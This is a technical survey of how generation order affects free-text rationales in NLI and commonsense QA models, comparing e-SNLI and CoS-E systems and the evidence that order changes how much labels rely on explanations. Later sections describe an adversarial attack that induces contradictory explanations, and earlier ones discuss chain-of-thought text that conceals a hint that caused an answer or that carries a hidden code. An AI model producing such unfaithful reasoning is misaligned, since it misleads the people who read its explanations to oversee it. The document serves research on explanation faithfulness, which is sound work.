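# Explaining Before or After the Answer: Generation Order in Models That Write Free-Text Rationales

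## The two orders and what each lets an explanation do

Some language models give a reason along with an answer. For example, a model that classifies pairs of sentences or answers multiple-choice questions may output its choice, called the label, together with a sentence or paragraph on why that choice fits. This text is called a free-text rationale, or simply an explanation. "Free-text" distinguishes it from an older kind of rationale that consists only of words picked out of the input. A fact-checker could use the explanation to decide whether to accept the answer, and an engineer could search it for signs that the model took a shortcut.

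Whether an explanation can serve those purposes depends on how it relates to the label, and the order in which the model generates the two seems to affect that relationship directly. In explain-then-predict, the model generates the explanation first and then gives the label with the explanation available. In predict-then-explain, the model gives the label first and then explains it. An explanation generated before the label may still not have influenced it, so the question is whether generation order alone changes how much the label depends on the explanation.

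Much of the work on this uses a task called natural language inference. The model receives a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes it false, and neutral if it does neither. For example, the premise "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" entails the hypothesis "A man is touching a truck". If the hypothesis were that the man owns the truck, the label would be neutral, and if it were that nobody is near the truck, the label would be contradiction. The truck pair comes from *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which added human-written explanations to a large existing inference dataset. The annotator's explanation for the pair is "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it", which supplies everyday knowledge that neither sentence states.

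Camburu and colleagues trained models in both orders, and called it more natural to think of the explanation first and then decide the label from it. The thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which covers the same models, gives a more ambitious reason for putting the explanation first, which is that it should make the explanation more likely to be faithful to how the model decides.

### One distribution, two ways to write it

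Call the input $x$, the label $y$ and the explanation $e$. Everything a model might output for a given input is then a joint distribution $p(y,e\mid x)$, a list of every label-explanation pair with its probability. The chain rule of probability splits that distribution in two ways:

$$p(y,e\mid x) = p(e\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,e) = p(y\mid x)\,p(e\mid x,y).$$

*Are Training Resources Insufficient?* (Jang and Lukasiewicz, 2021) uses the two products to define the two orders. The product that begins with $p(e\mid x)$ is explain-then-predict, in which the model draws an explanation from the input, then a label from the input and the explanation. The product that begins with $p(y\mid x)$ is predict-then-explain. Both equalities hold for any distribution, so a model of either kind could in principle produce the same outputs with the same probabilities as a model of the other kind.

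When a language model generates the text, the order determines whether the explanation can affect the label. The model works from left to right, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and computes the probabilities for each token from the text before it. If the label comes first, the model computes it from the input alone, so deleting the explanation or replacing it with its opposite leaves the label unchanged. If the explanation comes first, the model computes the label from both the input and the explanation, so changing the explanation may change the label. From here on, "reliance" means how much the label would change if someone altered the explanation but kept the input the same.

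Even when a model writes the label first, training it to write explanations may improve its labels, or at least change them, because both tasks use the same weights. But the explanation it writes for a particular input comes after the label, so it cannot affect that label.

Two mathematically equal products can also differ in how easy they are to learn. Jang and Lukasiewicz point out that the factor $p(y\mid x)$ contains no explanation, so a predict-then-explain system can train its label model on plentiful examples that have only labels. The explain-then-predict label model needs an explanation for every training example, and explanations are expensive to collect. It is also usually trained on human explanations but then used with machine-generated ones, which are worse. So if a label-first system is more accurate, the reason may be that it had more or better training data, and the accuracy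 gap alone doesn't measure reliance.

### What the label model receives

The order determines when the explanation appears, but published systems also differ a good deal in what else the label model has to work with. A pipeline has two separately trained models, one that writes the explanation and one that gives the label, while a joint model generates both in a single sequence.

| Design | Comes first | Available when the label is computed | Can a changed explanation change the label? |
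|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, explanation-only label model | Explanation | Explanation | Yes, and nothing else can |
| Pipeline, label model with input | Explanation | Input and explanation | Possibly |
| Joint model, explanation first | Explanation | Input and explanation | Possibly |
| Joint model, label first | Label | Input | No |
| Prompted language model | Either | Input, plus the explanation if it comes first | Possibly, if the explanation comes first |

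The explain-then-predict system of Camburu and colleagues is explanation-only, so it does not strictly implement the factorization above. It uses $p(y\mid e)$ in place of $p(y\mid x,e)$, which is harmless only if the explanation contains everything the label depends on. Camburu and colleagues give a case where it doesn't. "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". A label model that receives only this explanation has to guess. Their system still works because annotators mostly phrased their explanations in ways that reveal the label.

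On other tasks the loss is larger. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) describe a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The label model receives the answer choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and the explanation that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time, but not the question. To measure the effect of withholding the input, they gave human-written explanations to two versions of T5, a general text-to-text model, one of which also received the input. The input raised accuracy from 97.67% to 98.72% on e-SNLI, and from 68.63% to 80.84% on the five-option version of CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions with human explanations. The explanation preceded the label in both versions, so the twelve-point gap on CoS-E comes from whether the model sees the input,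 not from the order. Several early comparisons change both at once by comparing an explanation-only pipeline with a label-first joint model.

Giving the label model the input along with the explanation restores accuracy, but the model may then ignore the explanation. In the explain-then-predict design that Jang and Lukasiewicz tested, an explainer receives the premise that a land rover is being driven across a river and the hypothesis that a vehicle is crossing a river, and writes "A land rover is a vehicle". The label model then receives all three sentences. It may combine them, or work out entailment from the premise and hypothesis alone. Kumar and Talukdar (2020) note in *NILE* that simply appending the input to the explanations leaves the designer with no control over whether the label model uses them.

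Their own system tries to keep the input while making the label depend on the explanations. Three generators, one for each label, write an explanation supporting that label, whether or not it is right. A scorer then rates the explanations, and the highest score decides the label. In the simplest version the scorer rates each explanation separately, so if it ignored the explanations, all three labels would get the same score. It is hard to say which order this system follows, since each explanation depends on a candidate label but comes before the final one. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, built a similar system and treat order as two separate choices: whether the explanation depends on a label or only on the input, and whether it feeds into the label model or is only an extra thing to learn during training. One of their four combinations has no order,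 because it produces the label and the explanation as separate outputs of shared weights, with neither available to the other.

With large prompted models, reversing the order now takes almost no work. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, showed Llama 2 models twenty solved examples before each new problem and switched the order by swapping the label line and the explanation line. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) also compares both orders, using two stages, for questions about images. In one variant, the model answers before a follow-up message asks why. In the other, the first message asks for the explanation before the model answers. Chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, counts as explain-then-predict under this scheme, and Siegel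 and colleagues classify it that way. The input stays in the context throughout.

Not everyone uses the terms this way. The survey *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) reserves "explain-then-predict" for systems whose label depends solely on the explanation, and classifies chain of thought as "predict-and-explain". Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes explain-then-predict as $p(y\mid x,e)$, where the input is also available, but cites as an example the 2018 model of Camburu and colleagues, which predicted the label from the explanation alone. Two authors can therefore reach opposite conclusions about "explain-then-predict" and both be right about the systems they tested.

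### Same outputs, different reliance

A small calculation shows how much the outputs of a model can hide. Suppose the answer to some question is yes or no, and that explanations come in two kinds, those that support yes and those that are contrary to it. The model answers yes with probability 0.7. After a yes it writes a supporting explanation with probability 0.9, and after a no with probability 0.2. Multiplying gives the joint distribution:

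| | Supporting explanation | Contrary explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| No | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.00 |

The model described so far predicts and then explains, but an explain-then-predict model can produce the same table. It writes a supporting explanation with probability 0.69, and then answers yes with probability 0.63/0.69, or about 0.91. It writes a contrary explanation with probability 0.31, and then answers yes with probability 0.07/0.31, or about 0.23. Comparing the frequencies in a million outputs from each model would not distinguish them.

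If we replace the explain-then-predict model's supporting explanation with a contrary one before it predicts the label, the probability of yes falls from 0.91 to 0.23. The same swap leaves the predict-then-explain model's probability of yes at 0.7, because that model computes the label before it generates any explanation.

The explanations are equally informative in both cases. An observer who knows the table but not the explanation does best by always guessing yes, and is right 70% of the time. An observer who also sees the explanation can guess yes after a supporting one and no after a contrary one, and is right 0.63 + 0.24 = 87% of the time. Hase and colleagues use the term simulatability for how well an observer can predict a model's output with the help of its explanations, and the two models are equally simulatable.

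So far order has made all the difference to reliance. That is partly because the example was chosen with both kinds of explanation occurring on the same input. Consider instead an input on which the model always says yes and always writes a supporting explanation. An explain-then-predict model trained on such cases minimizes, for this input,

$$-\log p(\text{supporting}\mid x) - \log p(\text{yes}\mid x,\text{supporting}),$$

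and the loss reaches zero when both probabilities are 1. The quantity $p(\text{yes}\mid x,\text{contrary})$ appears nowhere in it. One model might set that quantity to 1, and go on saying yes whatever text someone puts in front of the label. Another might set it to 0 and reverse its answer the moment the explanation turns. They have the same training loss and the same outputs on this input, and one has no reliance while the other has as much as it is possible to have. Both explain first.

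This second case is closer to how researchers train such models. Camburu and colleagues collected one explanation for each training pair, written by someone who already knew the label, so the truck pair never comes with an argument that the man isn't touching the truck. The training data includes thousands of arguments for contradiction, but only alongside pairs that are contradictions. Annotation errors aside, the input and the wording of the explanation always indicate the same label, and a label model that learns to use either will do well. What it does when they disagree depends on how the network happens to generalize from other inputs, because the training loss doesn't determine it.

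One could decide it by training on disagreements. Kumar and Talukdar did something similar for a slightly different reason. They worried that their scorer would learn to recognize the typical form of, say, an entailment explanation, and then check whether the sentence pair was an entailment without using the explanation's content. So for each training pair they drew explanations at random from other pairs with the same label, and trained the scorer to rate the pair's own explanation above them. The drawn explanations are irrelevant, while those in the example above are contrary, but both bring ill-fitting explanations into the loss. Kumar and Talukdar concede that other biases could remain.

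### Association, reliance and explanatory faithfulness

In the two models with the identical table, the label and explanation vary together to the same degree, so in that sense they are equally associated. Association can also mean that both outputs depend on the same parts of the input. Wiegreffe and colleagues regard association as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, because a large enough model, trained both to label and to imitate human explanations, could learn to do each well without drawing on shared information. A measurement from inside the network has the same limit. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares the concepts active in a model when it answers directly with those active during its chain of thought, and treats overlap between them as correlation only. To test whether the shared concepts matter, the method removes them from the computation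 of the answer and records how far the answer's probability drops. A drop near zero may mean that the reasoning is an afterthought.

Reliance is a causal property of the explanation's text. A third property, explanatory faithfulness, concerns whether what the text says is true. An explanation has it if it reports the factors that in fact determined the label, whether it came before or after the label. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, isolate this property with two copies of a model, one given the false fact that Berlin is the capital of France and the other the false fact that London is. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both copies should answer no. The explanation that Berlin is the capital is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second, though the question, answer and wording are the same.

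Siegel and colleagues, whose terms these partly are, contrast explanatory faithfulness with "causal faithfulness", which adds the requirement that the prediction depend on the generated reasoning. The added requirement is reliance. They observe that it calls for a particular structure, at a minimum an explanation that precedes the label, whereas an explanation written afterwards can still be accurate. One of their own examples shows how. Llama 2 70B, working label first, judged the claim that some horses are scrawny against a sentence about four horses pulling a carriage. It called the claim neutral and put contradiction at 23.6%. Siegel and colleagues inserted the word "joyous" before "horses", and contradiction rose to 94.4%. The model's new explanation was "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." As logic that is poor, but it names the word that moved the label. The label's reliance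 on the explanation was nil. (One mention of one word doesn't prove much about the rest of the computation, of course.)

The reverse combination is just as easy to construct. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, with the wrong sum, 32, in its prompt. The model works through the steps, copies 32 into the last one without mentioning the prompt, and answers 32 instead of 30. If someone corrected the last step by hand, the answer might well change to 30, so the answer may rely heavily on the written text. But the text leaves out the hint, which caused the error.

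Kumar and Talukdar make a related argument against the explanation-only pipeline, where the label model relies entirely on the explanation by construction. They say the explainer must already have inferred the correct label to write an explanation of it. Human explanations for different labels tend to follow different templates, so the label model only has to recognize the template. On this account, the explainer settles on the label before writing the first word, and the explanation passes the label to the label model without being the reason for it. Whether real explainers work this way is an empirical question, but the argument does show that guaranteeing the label model's reliance on the explanation doesn't establish how the explainer arrived at its text.

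Researchers disagree over whether reliance should count as part of faithfulness. Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a chain of thought to be a faithful explanation: its steps are causally relevant (negating one should change the answer), the conclusion depends on them, they disclose every critical causal factor, and the reasoning is sound, although they apply this last condition less strictly. These conditions are reasonable for text that precedes an answer. But every label-first explanation, even an accurate one, would fail the relevance condition, so it seems better to treat reliance and faithfulness as separate properties. Siegel and colleagues give two more reasons to separate them. First, capable models may solve a growing range of tasks without written reasoning, which would make reliance hard to ensure however accurate the text is. Second, a model could rely on its written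 reasoning but use words in ways no human reader would, because their meanings have drifted or because the text contains a hidden code.

An experimenter can also use the distinction to choose which factor to intervene on. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) distinguishes editing a chain of thought, which tests the decision given the text, from testing a self-explanation, which means holding the answer fixed and asking what produced the explanation. In the notation above, the first probes $p(y\mid x,e)$ and the second probes $p(e\mid x,y)$. Reliance is easier to test than explanatory faithfulness, since one can change the text and see whether the label changes. Testing explanatory faithfulness requires some independent knowledge of what determined the label, and the available substitutes for that knowledge are unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava tried seven measures of faithfulness on edited models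 like their two copies, where the right explanation was known in advance, and the measures often did no better than chance.

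## The e-SNLI and CoS-E models: explanation before or after the label

To compare the two orders, Camburu and colleagues first collected human explanations for about 570,000 sentence pairs from the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI). They showed each pair and its correct label to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers highlighted the words they considered essential to the label, then wrote an explanation that had to contain at least half of those words and some others, since a good explanation connects the important words. They had to highlight something in the premise for entailment and something in both sentences for contradiction. For neutral pairs they could highlight only the hypothesis, a rule meant to keep them from confusing it with the premise.

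Camburu and colleagues also searched for uninformative templates, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", and collected new explanations to replace the 11% that came close to one. They then graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations, giving partial credit to those that made only some of the necessary points, and found an error rate of 9.62%. The rate was by far the highest for entailment, at 19.55%, because workers often stopped after one point and many hypotheses repeat part of the premise, which leaves little to explain.

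*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) criticizes many explanation datasets because their annotators explained a label that was already fixed. It asks annotators to choose a label and explain their own choice. An explain-then-predict model trained on e-SNLI learns to write an explanation before any label exists, using explanations that people wrote after seeing the label. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of explanation datasets, reports that Camburu and co-authors later listed 28 of the label-specific templates behind Kumar and Talukdar's argument.

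### What a model can do with the hypothesis alone

SNLI's hypotheses are known to contain clues to their labels. "Nobody" appears mostly in contradictions, for example, and "friends" very often in neutral pairs. A model given only the hypothesis can label 67% of the test pairs correctly. To test whether such shortcuts also yield good explanations, Camburu and colleagues trained two networks on hypotheses alone, one to output labels and the other to write explanations. On the first 100 test pairs, the label network got 66 right, while the explanations scored 6.83 out of 100. They conclude that shortcuts are about ten times less useful for correct explanations than for correct labels.

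The factor of ten is a slight overstatement, since random guessing gets a third of the labels right and almost none of the explanations. The experiment still suggests that a model that writes a correct explanation has probably used both sentences, but we learn little from it about models that write incorrect ones. A network that has learned to associate "friends" with neutral pairs could begin its explanation with "just because" and finish it badly, and the explanation could still lead the next model to the right label.

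### Two models trained on e-SNLI

Both of the main models extend InferSent, an existing network that turns the premise into a vector $u$ and the hypothesis into a vector $v$, and combines them as

$$f = [\,u,\; v,\; |u-v|,\; u\odot v\,],$$

where the last two parts are the entry-by-entry difference (without its sign) and product.

In the label-first model, PredictAndExplain, a classifier computes the label from $f$. A decoder, which is a second network that writes one word at a time, then produces the explanation. It receives $f$ at every step, and its first word is the label. During training this is the correct label, and at test time it is the one the classifier chose. The two parts train together on the loss

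$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ is there because the explanation loss adds up over many words and would otherwise be far larger than the label loss. Camburu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9, and 0.6 gave the best label accuracy.

The classifier never receives the explanation. The decoder receives the label the classifier chose but, as *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* points out, has no access to the classifier's inner workings. Training on explanations hardly changed test accuracy, which averaged 83.96% over five training runs, against 84.01% for the same network trained without them. The model can also give a correct label with a wrong explanation. On MultiNLI, an inference dataset that covers many genres of speech and writing, it labelled 57.16% of pairs correctly without further training.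 Among the first 100 pairs, only 1.92% of its explanations for correct labels were correct, and most were nonsense or off-topic.

ExplainThenPredict consists of two networks trained separately. The first is the same encoder and decoder without the classifier or the label as first word, so it writes the explanation from $f$ alone. Camburu and colleagues also built a version with attention, which lets the decoder draw on individual words of the premise and hypothesis. The second network predicts the label from the explanation alone. Given human explanations, it is right 96.83% of the time.

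The 96.83% accuracy is surprisingly high, given that "A woman is a person" can explain both an entailment and a contradiction. But if a woman is in the park, annotators could also explain the contradiction by writing "There cannot be no person in the park", which reveals the label by itself. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* says that most explanations in e-SNLI are of this kind. The accuracy therefore shows how rarely the wording leaves the label in doubt. A network could reach it by following the arguments or by recognizing phrases like "cannot be" and "just because", and the accuracy doesn't show which.

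| | PredictAndExplain | ExplainThenPredict | ExplainThenPredict with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the label model | Premise and hypothesis | Explanation only | Explanation only |
| Criterion for choosing the final version | Label accuracy | Fit to human explanations | Fit to human explanations |
| Decoder size | 512 | 1024 | 1024 |
| Label accuracy on the test set | 83.96% | 81.59% | 81.71% |
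| Correct explanations among correct labels, first 100 test pairs | 34.68% | 49.8% | 64.27% |

### Right labels and right reasons

Camburu and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that explaining first slightly lowers accuracy but gives "a better trust" that the model reaches a correct label "for the right reasons".

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* specifies in a table caption that all three percentages cover only the pairs, out of the first 100, that each model labelled correctly. The 2018 paper states this restriction only for PredictAndExplain's 34.68%, which covers 80 pairs, and leaves unclear whether the other two figures cover all of the first 100 explanations. Because the models didn't all label the same pairs correctly, the three groups overlap but aren't identical, and each probably has about 80 pairs. The difference between two percentages then has a standard error of up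 to about 8 points. The plain explain-first model's 15-point lead is about two standard errors, which is suggestive, and the attention version's 30-point lead is unlikely to be chance.

The cause of the explain-first model's lead in explanation quality is harder to identify. Camburu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the final version of PredictAndExplain only for label accuracy, whereas they chose the final versions of the others for how well they predicted the words of human explanations. The explain-first decoder was also twice as large and was trained without a competing label loss. Any of these differences could have improved the explanations regardless of order. The two-point loss in label accuracy may also have a cause other than order, because the explain-first label model did not receive the premise and hypothesis.

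Adding attention is a useful comparison because it leaves the generation order unchanged. It raised the share of correct explanations by 14.5 points, about as much as the gap between the first two models in the table. But label accuracy rose by only 0.12 points, well within the variation between training runs. If the label model were using the substance of the explanations, one would expect much better explanations to give noticeably better labels. The result fits better with a label model that relies mostly on the type of argument rather than its quality.

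In one printed example, the explain-first model without attention reached the right label from a wrong explanation. The premise is that three firefighters come out of a subway station, and the hypothesis is that they are putting out a fire inside one. The model wrote that the firemen "are putting out of a subway station" and that this doesn't imply they are putting out a fire. Camburu and colleagues scored the explanation zero, while noting that it is one word away from being correct. The label model, which relied entirely on this explanation, still correctly output neutral. The explanation has the form "The fact that … doesn't imply that …", which nearly matches one of the neutral templates that Camburu and colleagues had compiled for their filter.

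The conclusion about right reasons holds in the sense that a label model given only a correct explanation has at least received a correct argument, which no label-first design can offer. But even the attention version's explanations lost more than a third of the available marks on pairs that it labelled correctly, and a correct explanation does not show how the first network arrived at it. The label model is right on nearly 97% of human explanations and about 82% of generated ones, so most of the errors probably arise when the first network writes an explanation for the wrong label, as Kumar and Talukdar's argument predicts.

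*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* makes a weaker claim about the same experiment, that explaining first can make explanations more correct when the label is correct. It distinguishes correct explanations, which are good arguments for the true label, from faithful ones, and leaves open whether the generated explanations are reliable clues to how the model decides. A later attack got the explain-first model to generate contradictory explanations, which is further reason for caution.

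### The comparison with other models and with images

Kumar and Talukdar rebuilt both the explain-first and label-first systems with the same, stronger models, using GPT-2, a pretrained language model, to write explanations and RoBERTa, a pretrained text encoder, to classify. Their label-first system classifies the sentence pair and then generates an explanation with a model trained only on explanations for that label. Five annotators graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs. Among correctly labelled pairs, 92.47% of the explain-first system's explanations were correct (77 pairs), against 90.44% for the label-first system (90 pairs). This two-point difference is much smaller than the 2018 gap and too small to be meaningful with so few pairs. Across all 100 pairs, the label-first system produced more correct explanations, 81.4 against 71.2, because it got more labels right.

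The explain-first system still had lower label accuracy, 86.22% against 91.49%. But its label model again received only the explanation, and most of the loss seems to come from withholding the premise and hypothesis. In the system with three generators, the version that classifies from all three explanations together reached 88.11% with the explanations alone and 91.12% when it also received the premise and hypothesis.

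Outside the training data, the label-first system was better at both labelling and explaining. On MultiNLI, it labelled 79.29% of pairs correctly, compared with 56.11% for the explain-first system. Among the correctly labelled pairs that three annotators checked, 69.08% of the label-first explanations were correct, compared with 47.22% of the explain-first ones. What an explain-first model learns about the form of SNLI explanations seems to be of limited use on other kinds of text.

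The 2018 pattern also appears in a version of the task with images. SNLI's premises began as photo captions, so the photos can replace them, and the model judges whether a sentence follows from an image. A photo often shows what its caption leaves out, and about 31% of the neutral labels were wrong as a result. Do, Camburu and colleagues (2020), in *e-SNLI-VE*, corrected these labels in the validation and test sets but not in the training set. The label-first model then reached 73% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the three labels), and the explain-first model reached 69.40%. Among explanations that accompanied correct labels, Do, Camburu and colleagues judged 20% of the label-first model's and 35% of the explain-first model's to be relevant.

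Do and colleagues used the same selection criteria as in 2018 and again withheld the input from the explain-first label model, so the agreement between the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of order any better. The explanations also suited the task poorly because workers had written most of them about captions. In a sample of 100 from the validation set, only 57% were relevant to the image. *e-ViL* (2021) later released an updated dataset with over 430,000 examples. One example in Do and colleagues' paper resembles the firefighter case. The explain-first model wrote a sentence of the form "Just because … doesn't mean …", and the label model correctly output neutral. Do and colleagues comment that the sentence makes sense but doesn't explain the label because it is irrelevant to the image.

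### CoS-E, where the label model keeps the question

Explaining first lowered label accuracy in these e-SNLI comparisons, but Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) reported the opposite on multiple-choice questions in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. They built Common Sense Explanations (CoS-E) by collecting explanations for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with three answer choices in its first version and five in version 1.11. As with e-SNLI, workers saw the correct answer, highlighted words in the question and then wrote an explanation. CoS-E is noisier than e-SNLI and has only one explanation per question. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) observes that CoS-E explanations combine the question with the correct answer, whereas those in ECQA, a later dataset built on the same questions, add knowledge that helps to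 answer them. *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023) cites evidence that people prefer ECQA's explanations.

Rajani and colleagues built a two-stage system called Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations (CAGE). GPT, an early language model from OpenAI, is first trained on CoS-E to write explanations. BERT, a pretrained text encoder, then scores each answer choice separately, given the question and the generated explanation, and picks the one with the highest score. They trained GPT in two settings. In the "reasoning" setting, which is explain-then-predict, GPT receives the question and choices followed by "commonsense says". In the "rationalization" setting, it also receives the answer, followed by "because".

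On the validation questions, BERT got 63.8% right without explanations, 65.5% with human explanations available only during training, and 72.6% with CAGE's reasoning explanations both in training and when answering. The difference between the last two figures suggests that having an explanation when answering can help beyond the benefit of training with one. But CAGE also adds a second pretrained model, GPT, so the gain may come from GPT's knowledge and not from the order. On the test set, Rajani and colleagues report a 10-point improvement over the previous best result. That result came from GPT answering directly, so the 8.8-point gain over BERT on validation is the fairer measure of what explanations add.

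The advantage disappeared on version 1.11, which has five answer choices. CAGE got 55.7%, BERT alone 56.7%, and BERT with explanations only in training 58.2%. Hase and colleagues consider this version's explanations worse than those of the first, which may be part of the reason. But the errors that Rajani and colleagues describe suggest that the classifier was also part of the problem. Asked where to store spare linens near your socks, CAGE wrote that a "dresser drawer is the only place" for linens, and BERT still chose another answer. They found many cases where the explanation contained the correct answer but the classifier didn't use it.

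Rajani and colleagues rewrote 50 explanations by hand to be misleading, and accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, below the 50% of the baseline without explanations. Accuracy would not have fallen if BERT had ignored the explanations, so its labels depended on them to some extent on these questions. However, the test is small, and they also mention a model trained on misleading explanations, so the explanations may have been changed during training as well as at the time of answering.

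Wiegreffe and colleagues found that a T5 label model does worse on CoS-E without the question. BERT's accuracy also fell, from 89.8% to 84.5%, when Rajani and colleagues removed the question but kept the human explanations.

Rajani and colleagues report less evidence for rationalization. They say that it beats the previous best model by 6%, but their results tables have no row for it. It is unclear what this figure measures, because an explanation written after an answer cannot make that answer more accurate. They also give a figure of about 6% for the model that had human explanations only in training, which suggests a benefit from training, although they don't say so.

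The explanations from the two settings were often identical, or differed only in word order or in which answer choice they named. For a question about where a hiker put his food, the explanation was "a backpack is a place to store food and supplies" in the reasoning setting and "a backpack is used to carry food and supplies" in the rationalization setting. People who tried to guess the answer from the explanation alone were right 42% of the time in either setting, and 52% of the time with human explanations.

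Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, take this similarity as a sign that GPT may not depend on the answer it receives. The label would then have little influence on the explanation despite coming first in the prompt, which is a problem if the explanation is meant to be about that label. Another possibility is that GPT already infers the answer from the question, as Kumar and Talukdar argue for natural language inference, so supplying the answer adds nothing. This seems less likely here, because GPT on its own answered only 54.8% of the test questions correctly, so its implied answer should often have differed from the supplied one. One could test whether the explanation depends on the answer by supplying a different answer to the same question, but Rajani and colleagues report no such test.

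## Contradictory explanations of the same scene or question

Grading explanations one at a time, as the e-SNLI studies did, misses contradictions between them. For example, a model might explain one answer about a photo with "there is a dog in the image" and another answer about the same photo with "there is no dog in the image", and either explanation might pass on its own. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind!*, built an automatic search for such pairs. They ran it on the best explainer among the 2018 e-SNLI models, ExplainThenPredict with attention, which explains first and predicts the label from the explanation alone.

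### How the attack works

The attack divides each input into a fixed context and a variable part that it may rewrite. In natural language inference, the premise is the context and the hypothesis is the variable part, so the contradictory explanations come from two inputs with the same premise but different hypotheses. The premise has to stay fixed because many explanations conflict only if they are about the same scene. Others, such as "A woman is a person" and "A woman is not a person", conflict whatever the scene. For those, the attack could rewrite the premise as well, which Camburu and colleagues left for later work.

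The attack has five steps:

1. Train a reverse model that receives a premise and an explanation and writes a hypothesis to fit them. On the test set, this model reproduced the original hypothesis word for word 32.78% of the time.
2. Take the attacked model's explanation for a test pair and write a list of statements that contradict it.
3. Give each of these statements to the reverse model, along with the original premise, and collect the hypotheses it writes.
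4. Give the attacked model the original premise with each new hypothesis, and collect its new explanations.
5. Count a contradiction if a new explanation exactly matches a statement on the list from step 2.

Camburu and colleagues used two rules to write the contradictory statements. One deletes "not" or "n't" from the explanation; they didn't add negations because that could produce ungrammatical sentences. The other uses the label-specific templates found throughout e-SNLI. "Dog is a type of animal" fits an entailment template, so the attack puts "dog" and "animal" into the neutral and contradiction templates, producing statements such as "not every dog is animal" and "dog is not animal". Only 2.6% of the test items had neither a negation nor a matching template. Many of the statements are clumsy, but the reverse model had learned to write human hypotheses and still performed well on them.

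One of the pairs that the attack found has the premise "A guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair":

| | Original input | Generated input |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A guy is outside in the snow. | The guy is outside. |
| Label | Entailment | Contradiction |
| Explanation | Snowboarding is done outside. | Snowboarding is not done outside. |

The attack produced 1,044 pairs of contradictory explanations from the 9,824 test items. Often several generated hypotheses led to the same two explanations, so only 540 of the pairs are distinct. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of these by hand and judged 82% of the generated hypotheses realistic. Most of the unrealistic ones repeated a word, as in "A kid is riding a helmet with a helmet on training." Applying the 82% to all 540 pairs gives about 443, or 4.51% of the number of test items, which they report as the success rate.

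The attack searches for hypotheses that lead to contradictions, so the 4.51% does not measure how often the model would contradict itself in ordinary use. It is not an upper limit either, since the exact-match rule misses contradictions in slightly different words. Camburu and colleagues also looked for contradictions by reading explanations from the test set, and found none. The first 50 covered such different subjects that a conflict was unlikely, so they grouped explanations by words that the attack had shown to be vulnerable. They read 20 of the 1,150 that mention a woman and all 16 that mention snowboarding. Only one mentioned a prisoner, so they had nothing to compare it with. They also tried hand-made inputs that had confused other models, and the model explained correctly that a swan is a bird and that not all birds are swans. They conclude that contradictions are infrequent, though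 a simple search can still find hundreds.

### An unfaithful explanation or a faulty decision

Nothing in this model's design makes its explanations agree with each other, and because it explains first and the label depends entirely on the explanation, the contradictions carry over into the labels. When "Snowboarding is done outside" became "Snowboarding is not done outside", the label changed from entailment to contradiction, although the snowboarder is outside under either hypothesis. Camburu and colleagues weren't trying to change labels, but they note that with this design an attack on the explanations very probably changes the labels too.

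Camburu and colleagues argue that a contradiction between a model's explanations exposes at least one of two faults: an explanation that doesn't describe how the model decided, or a faulty decision process. In their example, a model answers two questions about the same photo. Asked whether it shows any animal, the model says yes because there is a dog. Asked whether a Husky is visible, it says no because there is no dog. If the photo does show a dog, the model may have detected it when processing the first question and missed it when processing the second. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the decision process would be at fault. Or the model may have detected the dog both times and written a false explanation once. The explanations would read the same in either case, and Camburu and colleagues don't try to determine which fault caused the contradictions they found.

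For the model they attacked, the argument applies mainly to the first of the two networks. The second network received only the explanation, so the explanation can't misreport what that network used. But it may misreport why the first network wrote it. In the snowboarding case the second label is wrong, so the system as a whole made an error. Another pair, with the premise "Biker riding through the forest", is harder to judge. The model labels "Man riding motorcycle on highway" a contradiction because "Biker and man are different", then labels "A man rides his bike through the forest" an entailment because "A biker is a man". Both labels are reasonable, since a forest isn't a highway. The first network may have detected the difference in location and then written a stock sentence for contradictions, or it may not have used the location at all.

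### Newer models and an attempted repair

Four years later, Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023), in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, attacked stronger models with a faster method. It still uses a reverse model but writes the contradictions using ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts such as "a dirt bike is a motorcycle". The new rules add negations as well as removing them, replace one adjective or adverb with its opposite, and swap the last noun for an unrelated one, such as "plant" for "human". The method doesn't need templates written for each dataset, but Jang and colleagues did have to remove some bad entries from the database, including one that listed "man" as the opposite of "person".

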